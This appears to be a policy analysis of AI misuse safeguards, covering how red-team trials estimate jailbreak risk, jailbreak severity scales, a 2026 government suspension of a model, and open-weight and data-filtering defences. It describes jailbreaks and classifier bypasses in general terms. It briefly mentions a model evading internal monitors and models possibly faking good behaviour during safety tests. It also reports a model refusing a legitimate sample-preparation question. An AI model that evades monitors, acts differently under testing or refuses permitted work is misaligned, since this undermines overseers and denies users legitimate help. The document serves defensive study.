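The first claim rests on experts' interpretation of tests of the model's abilities. The claim is demanding because it rules out significant help to trained scientists and governments, whom ASL-3's threat model also mostly excludes. A developer that couldn't support it would need a separate argument for each additional route or kind of attacker.

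Most of the argument depends on the second claim, which has three parts. The developer must be able to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, if necessary by restricting access to the model. Its tests must not underestimate the risk over the coming month. The current risk estimate must be below the limit.

For the tests to be cautious enough, the questions must represent what an attacker would ask, and the safeguards tested must be no stronger than those customers encounter. The testers must be better at breaking safeguards than the average novice and have at least as many resources, so the developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards and pays them a bonus for succeeding. The testers should not own shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer not to find a problem that would delay a release.

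The developer measures account bans separately. Repeatedly banning testers would stop them from looking for jailbreaks, so the system only notifies them when it would have banned them and adds the time it would take to get a new account. A second team determines how long that takes by trying to get past the identity checks.

The model must also behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer would have to make that argument again for newer models, because OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers tell it to.

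For the third claim, the developer points to its own promises and argues that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. This support is weak because thieves might steal the model's weights, and a company under commercial pressure could weaken the safeguards itself.

Many points in the argument are supported only by "expert assessment". That may be unavoidable for a danger that has hardly ever occurred, but the argument's tidy structure can make its conclusion look more certain than the judgements that support it. The structure is still useful because critics can identify the exact claim they reject.

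### The uplift model with numbers

To turn hours of testing into an estimate of risk, Clymer and colleagues use a simple model. The risk in a year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

where a is the number of people who try, D is the average damage from a success, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the project. The uplift is the risk with the guarded AI model minus the risk with no AI model at all.

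Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If an attacker loses time E getting past them, the chance of success after t + E with the guarded model equals the chance after t with the unguarded one:

p_guarded(t + E) = p_unguarded(t)

In the full version, E grows with the number of questions the attacker needs answered, and the developer estimates it from the red-team trial.

Suppose that 100 novices a year try to make a weapon. Half give up after 10 weeks and half after 30. Without AI, nobody in the first group succeeds, and each person in the second has a 1 percent chance of success. A model without safeguards gives each novice a 0.2 percent chance for every week of useful help. Getting past the safeguards takes an attacker 10 weeks.

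| Situation | Chance for those who stop after 10 weeks | Chance for those who stop after 30 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Unguarded model | 2% | 6% | 4 |
| Guarded model | 0% | 4% | 2 |
| Guarded model with a public jailbreak | 2% | 6% | 4 |

The model adds 3.5 expected successes a year without safeguards and 1.5 with them. A developer whose limit was 2 additional successes a year could release the model only with safeguards. The safeguards protect completely against people who give up early but only partly against patient ones, who lose 10 weeks and still have 20 left.

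Once anyone can find a working jailbreak online, the safeguards no longer slow anyone down, and the expected number of successes returns to 4. The extra successes would take time to occur, because each project still takes weeks. If the developer stopped the jailbreak from working after four weeks, the jailbreak would have restored about a thirteenth of the help that the safeguards withhold in a year, adding about 0.15 expected successes instead of 2. Clymer and colleagues simulated a similar situation with their own example numbers. In their simulation, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, which was longer than the one month the developer allowed itself to respond.

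The result depends heavily on the 10-week figure. The four people who finished Anthropic's challenge needed 50 hours on average, a little over one working week. If every attacker needed only 50 hours to get past the safeguards, the expected number of successes in this example would be 3.75, barely below the 4 for an unguarded model. Fifty extra hours would do little to stop someone who is prepared to spend months.

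Breaking the safeguards could take much more effort in practice, for two reasons. The four were the most successful of hundreds of people who got past the first question, and most novices might never find a universal jailbreak on their own. An attacker may also have to start again whenever the developer repairs the classifier or closes the account. Bans and repairs can therefore contribute more to safety than the difficulty of the first break, so a developer should measure them too.

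Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. One assumption is that a novice benefits from only a fixed number of answers a day. If an attacker could collect a complete plan in an afternoon, a jailbreak that lasted one day might do nearly as much damage as one that lasted a month. They say their argument is hard to make for attacks that need only a few answers, and leave fast-moving attacks as an open question. Both limits make the argument hard to apply to cybersecurity.

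The paper calls its model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The model is too uncertain to show that a particular system is safe, but it shows which measurements matter. A developer that published only its red-team hours would leave out how long attackers persist and how quickly its own staff respond.

### Objections to the developers' evidence

Anthropic, which developed the safeguards, also chose the eight test questions, the pass mark and the model that did the grading, and it changed half of the questions between trials. With easier questions or a lower pass mark, more of the same attacks would have counted as "universal" jailbreaks.

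Developers can reply that they also let outsiders test their safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK institute, its US counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of their classifiers. Outside testers have clearly found things that the reward programme missed, and Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards because of one such discovery. But Cunningham and colleagues mention the outside experts' success against the cascade only in a footnote, and the company still decides who gets access and what to publish. As a partial remedy, Clymer and colleagues suggest keeping the test questions secret from the staff who build the safeguards. An independent body that set the questions and published the scores would answer the objection better.

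**The tested system differs from the one customers use.** Anthropic says this about its public challenge. The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 were smaller than those in the challenge and were required to block fewer harmless requests by mistake, so they might have been easier to break. They also covered biology, while the challenge was about chemistry.

Anthropic therefore tested the new classifiers on attacks that outside testers had successfully used against an early version. The new classifiers stopped 98.3 percent of them, compared with 93.1 percent for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This result is reassuring about old attacks but less informative about new ones, because people adapt their attacks to the system they face, which a fixed set of attacks can't reflect. The 2026 trials are better in this respect, since testers attacked the complete system that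 Anthropic had designed for public use.

**Outsiders can't fully check redacted reports.** The published version of Anthropic's ASL-3 report omits the details of the threat model and how the safeguards work on partners' systems. Readers can follow the report's argument, but it depends on the eight questions resembling what a weapon maker would need to know, and readers can't check whether they do.

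Some secrecy is justified, because publishing those questions with good answers would be reckless. But government scientists and cleared auditors outside the company can still read a full report in private and then state publicly whether they agree with its conclusions. Some material is also withheld for reasons other than safety. Anthropic, for example, withheld the section on partners' systems to protect confidentiality.

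**Testers' failure to break a safeguard is weak evidence that it is secure.** The 405 invited testers found no universal jailbreak, but in the public challenge that followed, four people got answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but experts outside the programme did. Both initial results depended on who was trying and for how long.

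If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The newest system went 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, so the true rate could be as high as one per 580 hours of similar effort. At that rate, if people around the world spent 5,800 hours a month attacking the system, they might find ten a month. The true rate could also be far lower.

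Defenders of the tests can accept all of this, because the arguments made by Anthropic and by Clymer and colleagues allow for the safeguards being broken. Both arguments depend on breaks being slow to find and quick to repair, and on testing continuing after release. This defence is sound, but it means that the evidence a developer gathers before release can never be enough. Anthropic could now test its 2025 forecast of how rarely highly effective public jailbreaks would be available by publishing how many have appeared since and how many days each one worked. For jailbreaks that Anthropic has already repaired, those figures would give attackers very little help.

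## How to judge the severity of a jailbreak

Red-team hours indicate how hard a safeguard is to break. Once someone reports a working jailbreak, the developer also has to judge how much damage it could do. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this so sharply that Claude Fable 5 went offline for more than two weeks.

### Three kinds of breach

Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how far they take a user past the classifier's boundary. A *minor jailbreak* gets the model to comply only with requests in the safety margin, or sometimes with the ambiguous ones just beyond it. A *narrow harmful jailbreak* gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing. A *universal jailbreak* gets it to engage in a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

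In the bread example, toasters were in the safety margin, so a minor jailbreak gets the user only an answer about toasters. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets them a recipe for rye bread but no other bread, and a universal one gets them answers about any bread.

Anthropic usually considers narrow harmful jailbreaks low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. That is reasonable for a weapons project that needs dozens of answers, but less reassuring in cybersecurity, where one answer may be enough.

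It can also be unclear how close a jailbreak comes to being universal. On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the US security think tank CNAS, Anthropic's own documentation for the model reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Both statements can be true if the jailbreak worked on only some kinds of request, but the label "non-universal" covers everything from a trivial breach to a nearly universal one.

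### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

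One official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an unspecified "national security threat". The formal order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

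On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed involved a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. After reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic disclosed that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to the findings. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally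 ask.

The order gave no technical details, and the fullest account of the government's reasoning comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. An administration official said other models were not national security threats because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

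Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its output, which attackers could get elsewhere. The official's comment suggests that the government was more concerned about what the model could do. A demonstration shows the least that a jailbreak can achieve, so officials could reasonably have feared that a technique that worked on simple flaws would also work on flaws only a Mythos-level model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and the government has not published evidence that it did.

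Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The 99 percent figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others.

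In September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws, which made much of the behaviour that had led to the order an ordinary feature of the product.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Security teams rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic argued that without an equivalent for jailbreaks, developers couldn't agree which to fix first and governments couldn't agree when to act. In early July, it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

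The level depends on four scores:

| Axis | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
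| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first axis concerns skill in hacking, and the third concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could save an expert hacker weeks of work but require great skill at prompting. The capability gain is lower if the model produces a few good answers among many wrong ones, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart.

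The rater adds up the four scores to get an initial level. If the capability gain is zero, the rating stops at CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use. The rater can raise the initial level but can't lower it, which prevents a company from arguing down an embarrassing score. Reasons to raise the level include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a combination with other unrepaired jailbreaks that makes each one worse.

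Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free logging component that a great many programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A technique that found only this flaw would score zero for breadth, but the rater could still raise the severity level, because Anthropic gives a new critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that might justify a higher level.

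If someone uses the same jailbreak today and gets the same answer, the capability gain is zero because Log4Shell is now public and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak is therefore rated CJS-0. The rating differs only because the tools available to everyone else have changed.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that jailbreak would also rate at or near CJS-0. Yet Anthropic responded by training a new classifier and accepted that it would mistakenly block programmers more often. A low score might not have prevented this, because the company was also trying to get a government order lifted.

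### Other proposals

CNAS published a rival scheme on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It would have CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from across the industry. The agencies would then judge each jailbreak on four axes:

- Universality: whether it works for one prompt, many prompts in a field, or several fields.
- Depth: whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
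- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is, and whether people could already get it.
- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Depth has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. It matters because a model that answers one forbidden question poses a different danger from one that will work on a forbidden project for hours.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a common CVSS-style scale for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The proposal may have grown out of the July draft, since Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all helped found the Forum, but this is unconfirmed. Four months after that draft, the industry was still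 discussing a proposal and had not agreed on a standard.

### The moving baseline

A scale that measures jailbreaks against current tools works unusually well for Log4Shell. Defenders have had years to repair the flaw, so a model that finds it is less dangerous than it once was. But the capability gain over current tools also falls to zero when rival models become able to find a flaw that is still unrepaired. In that case the danger has probably risen, because more attackers can find the flaw.

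The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this kind of gradual escalation "risk creep". It also warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The report leaves open whether the baseline should be fixed.

With a moving baseline, the least protected model can determine everyone's scores. If one company released a model that found serious flaws for anyone who asked, a jailbreak that got another company's model to do the same would score closer to CJS-0, even though attackers overall had become more capable.

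Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline for weapons avoids this problem. Developers could similarly score each cyber jailbreak twice, once against today's tools to help staff decide what to repair first, and once against the tools of a fixed year to show how much danger has built up across the industry.

### Who does the scoring

The rule against lowering a score doesn't prevent a developer from setting it too low initially. The developer judges the capability gain, and scoring that gain as zero ends the rating. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

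A jailbreak scores zero on the discoverability axis if the researcher who found it keeps it confidential, but gets the full score if the researcher publishes it. The developer may therefore treat the repair as less urgent when the researcher behaves responsibly. The developer also can't be sure that nobody else has found the same technique and kept quiet.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. It favours an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and US government agencies also have representatives among the founding members, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies'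 influence but not remove it.

The same article warns against relying too heavily on any severity score. CVSS scores measure how bad a software flaw could be in theory, but not whether attackers are using it or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on the score and now uses a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

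Jailbreak scores also leave out what the model can access where it is deployed. The same technique is much more dangerous on an agent that can change a company's live systems than on a chatbot that only answers questions. A developer can rate the technique, but each customer has to work out what the model can access in its own deployment. Resilient Cyber expects that most customers won't, because most never adjusted CVSS scores for software vulnerabilities to fit their own systems.

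### Why the cyber criteria may not suit biology

Anthropic wrote the draft scale for cyberattacks, and several of its criteria would work poorly for biological weapons. For example, a jailbreak's score on the capability-gain axis depends partly on whether it helps experts "and not only novices", but the attacker in the ASL-3 argument is a novice. A jailbreak that guided a beginner through every stage of making a known weapon might teach a specialist nothing, so it could miss the top score on that axis even though the ASL-3 safeguards are meant to prevent such jailbreaks.

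Ease of weaponization also means something different for cyber and biological jailbreaks. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that models can interact directly with code, command lines and networks. A cyber jailbreak that works on the first try may therefore lead to an attack almost at once, while a biological one still leaves the attacker with months of laboratory work. So the number of prompts a jailbreak takes is a poor guide to how soon anyone could be hurt.

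A moving baseline, which scores a jailbreak against what other models can already explain, is also harder to defend in biology than in software security. An old answer about a software flaw loses most of its value once the company has issued a repair and its customers have installed it. No comparable update makes people immune to a pathogen, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. If other models learn to explain the same dangerous method, the jailbreak's score falls even though the method is still dangerous.

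Anthropic's 2025 definition of a highly effective universal jailbreak fits biology better. A technique meets it if it draws out "detailed, accurate, and comprehensive information" on most questions in a field, which matches the threat from an attacker who needs help for months. But the definition sets a single threshold, so it doesn't help staff rank the jailbreaks that fall short. A biological scale could combine the share of questions answered with the quality of the answers, as Anthropic does when it decides how much to pay for a reported jailbreak.

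### Whether a narrow jailbreak can justify a recall

Anthropic's main objection to the June order was that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If finding one were enough to recall a model, Anthropic argued, the standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. The premise has theoretical support. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. A recall standard therefore can't reasonably require perfect safeguards. It could still cover serious jailbreaks, because the proof doesn't establish how hard such prompts are to find or how dangerous the answers would be.

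Supporters of the order can argue that officials had to act before they knew how far the technique could go. A suspension can end as soon as tests show that the danger is small, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. This is a good argument for a short pause, but it weakens each day, because testers can give weaker models the same task and check whether they produce the same results. The controls lasted 18 days, during which defenders also had no access to the model.

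The order was also badly matched to the problem. Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries. A ban on foreign nationals extended the block to engineers in allied countries and some of Anthropic's own staff. If the company had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could still have used the jailbreak.

Anthropic's statement that a narrow jailbreak should not be "cause for recalling a commercial model" is too broad. In the draft severity scale it published a few weeks later, Anthropic accepts that a single output can be severe enough to require a response even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. If a narrow jailbreak reliably produced working attacks on banks' payment systems and the developer couldn't fix it quickly, withdrawing the model would be justified. For jailbreaks that severe, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections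 as soon as it confirms the severity, but it doesn't promise to suspend access.

On the public evidence, the Amazon finding was far less serious than that. CNAS lists milder responses that a government could ask for first, including fixing the specific weakness, changing the safeguards more broadly, and limiting access to users who have verified their identity. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. One person told Axios that the order had instead created "a de-facto licensing regime", in which companies would avoid crossing the White House however severe a particular jailbreak was.

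## Models whose weights are public

When the US government ordered foreign users off Claude Fable 5, Anthropic shut the model down for everyone the same night. Nobody could do that with an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the weights keep their copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models.

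### What publication removes

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer use classifiers, account bans or logs. Further training can also undo the model's refusals, even by accident when a company adapts the model to its own work using harmless data. If a researcher reports a jailbreak, the developer can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone install it.

The largest open models need expensive hardware and skilled staff, which Tse and colleagues acknowledge concentrates the risk among people with more resources. But once one capable team has done the difficult work of stripping out the refusals and has published the altered copy, novices can use it too.

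### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models from February. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of these simulations. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

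The open models' own safeguards hardly affected the tests. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but not consistently enough to stop the testers. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two.

Later that month, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 known browser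 flaws, it never built an attack that took full control of the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Kimi K3's weaker results are compatible with AISI's estimate. Closed models made some of their largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open model would match them between August and November. AISI cautions that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. The simulated network had no active defenders, so completing the attack there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

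The gap depends on what the testers measure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but its hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In December 2025, AISI reported an overall gap of four to eight months, using other groups' data. There appears to be no comparable published estimate for biology, and AISI warns against inferring one from its cyber results.

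### Whether blocking only buys time

These figures support an objection to all safeguards on closed models. If an unguarded model of similar ability will be available within months, a patient attacker can wait for it, and the safeguards will have inconvenienced legitimate users in exchange for a short delay. Once the open model is available, blocking the same help on the closed one prevents very little misuse. Anthropic's original rule for software flaws accounted for this by restricting only flaws that other available models couldn't find, but its baseline for weapons is fixed at 2023 and so doesn't account for newer open models.

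In cybersecurity, even a short delay before an open model matches a closed one can be valuable. Suppose a new closed model can find a large set of serious flaws, and defenders who use it repair 15 percent of the remaining flaws each month. If an equally capable open model arrives after 10 months, about 20 percent of the flaws are left, compared with 32 percent after 7 months and 52 percent after 4 months. The repair rate is invented, but the example shows why defenders should worry that the gap is narrowing. They also need access to the closed model during the delay. A safeguard that blocks them along with the attackers wastes much of that time, which is a strong argument for trusted access.

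A few months are less useful in biology. Governments could use them to tighten the screening of DNA orders or prepare vaccines, but both usually take longer than repairing software. So the objection is harder to answer in biology if the gap there is as short as in cybersecurity. But an open model that is good at general biology may still be poor at the particular steps needed to make a weapon, and the public evidence doesn't settle this.

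The delay also recurs with each generation of models. If the gap stays at six months, the public has unguarded access to what the best models could do six months ago, but not to their newest abilities. Without safeguards on closed models, attackers would get those abilities on the day of release. Open-weight developers can also lengthen the gap by holding back a dangerous model, or try to make the published weights less dangerous.

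### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

A developer can remove hazardous texts before training begins, to keep the model from learning information it could later output. In the bread example, software would search the training data for words such as "sourdough" and "kneading". It could discard every document that contained several of them, or pass those documents to a classifier that separated recipes from restaurant reviews.

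In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep the models from learning a body of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two listed terms, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training data. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored many of them. The filtering increased the computation required by less than 1 percent.

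The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions without a list of possible answers, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models' ignorance lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, over ten times as many steps as the best safeguards added after training withstood.

But 10,000 steps are cheap to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume that the person already has suitable training texts and the skill to use them, which a novice may not. A filtered model can also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who has already found the information gains less from the model, though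 a novice might still want the model to explain it.

Discarding whole documents also removes harmless text. A filter for text about sourdough would discard an entire travel article on France because of one paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they discarded whole documents, the largest model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th. Removing tokens slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, but not of other subjects.

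Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much text as undoing *unlearning*, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. The filtered model could still learn to refuse. After the same refusal training, it declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model but did not decline noticeably more of the other questions. This partly answers the worry that a model needs to understand a dangerous subject to recognise it. However, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer might struggle to train them to refuse one medical topic but discuss another.

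Both experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but the trend may not continue in models many times the size.

### The result on protein models

Many specialised biology models are also open-weight. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from words. These models help scientists design medicines, but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Some developers therefore leave virus data out of training.

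Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. They tested how well each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering out the viral proteins made the models worse at viral proteins but mostly preserved their performance on others. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models' predictions of mutation effects improved 99 percent as much as the unfiltered models' for non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much for viral ones (plausible range 13 to 60 percent).

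Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none, so an average can overstate a filter's protection for a particular virus. The tests also measured skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

Further training on the filtered-out data restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a computing cost of less than $80 even for the largest model. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the safeguard as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. At present, the safeguard will stop only people who lack the data or the skill to remove it.

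Most of the relevant data for protein models is public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to it, because their models' performance on a virus family depended mostly on having data about that family. Less encouragingly, an earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025), found signs of dual-use knowledge in models whose training data had been filtered.

AI agents may also reduce the skill required. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters attackers instead of blocking them, and that language models can help people remove such safeguards. Keeping a biology model private may not be enough either, if agents can rebuild it from what its developer has disclosed. AISI and SecureBio have built a test of whether coding agents can recreate published biology tools from limited information, described in AISI's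 *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

### Training meant to resist removal

Developers can also try to make a trained model's safeguards harder to undo. One such method, *circuit breaking*, trains the model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material while leaving its processing of harmless material intact. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant biology in the prompt, models with circuit breaking often failed to use it, whereas filtering alone did not prevent its use. But circuit breaking wore off quickly under further training, even on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, though no combination withstood all of them.

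Unlearning has a similar weakness. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have repeatedly recovered the hidden knowledge. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) seeks a stronger defence by attacking the model during training so that it learns to resist. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode when training continues.

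Another approach is to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and remove that part before publishing the weights. A developer could then publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted users, without training two models.

### What developers test before publishing

Anyone can alter an open-weight model, so testing it only as released can greatly understate the danger. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers try to remove the safeguards themselves, measure what the altered model can do, and compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere. Their framework also sets a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's developer can still monitor users and cut them off.

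Under the framework, a developer may publish a model's weights in full only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable after someone had removed the safeguards. A more dangerous model gets a restricted or staged release, and the developer suspends the release of one that crosses a "red line". Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3, citing its dual-use risks. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then other customers could use it through Z.AI's own service, and Z.AI published the weights only after the safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time and is better evidence than a written policy, but outsiders can't tell from the order of release how dangerous an altered GLM-5.3 would be.

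Tse and colleagues also recommend periodic reviews of the risk accumulated over successive releases, because comparing each release with what is already available can hide a gradual rise in danger.

By 2025, several developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders can test the published weights, but the release can't be undone if the filter turns out to be weak.

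### The case for openness

Much safety research depends on open weights. Scientists who study how a model works internally need to examine its parameters and activations, and AISI's researchers use open models for some of this work. Outsiders can also directly check what an open developer says about its model, whereas readers of a closed developer's redacted report mostly have to trust it.

Researchers in other fields also benefit from open-weight models when closed models refuse their requests. The bede.im comparison of biology answers reports that Claude Opus 5.5 declined, on biosecurity grounds, to explain a method of preparing patient samples for genetic analysis, while all four open-weight models answered. One question can't show how often such refusals happen, but preparing patient samples is the kind of legitimate work that a wide safety margin tends to block.

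Open models also make their users less dependent on a few companies and governments. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer or a foreign government decides, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access for more than two weeks because of a dispute they had no part in. A hospital can use an open model while keeping patients' records on its own computers, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one to their needs.

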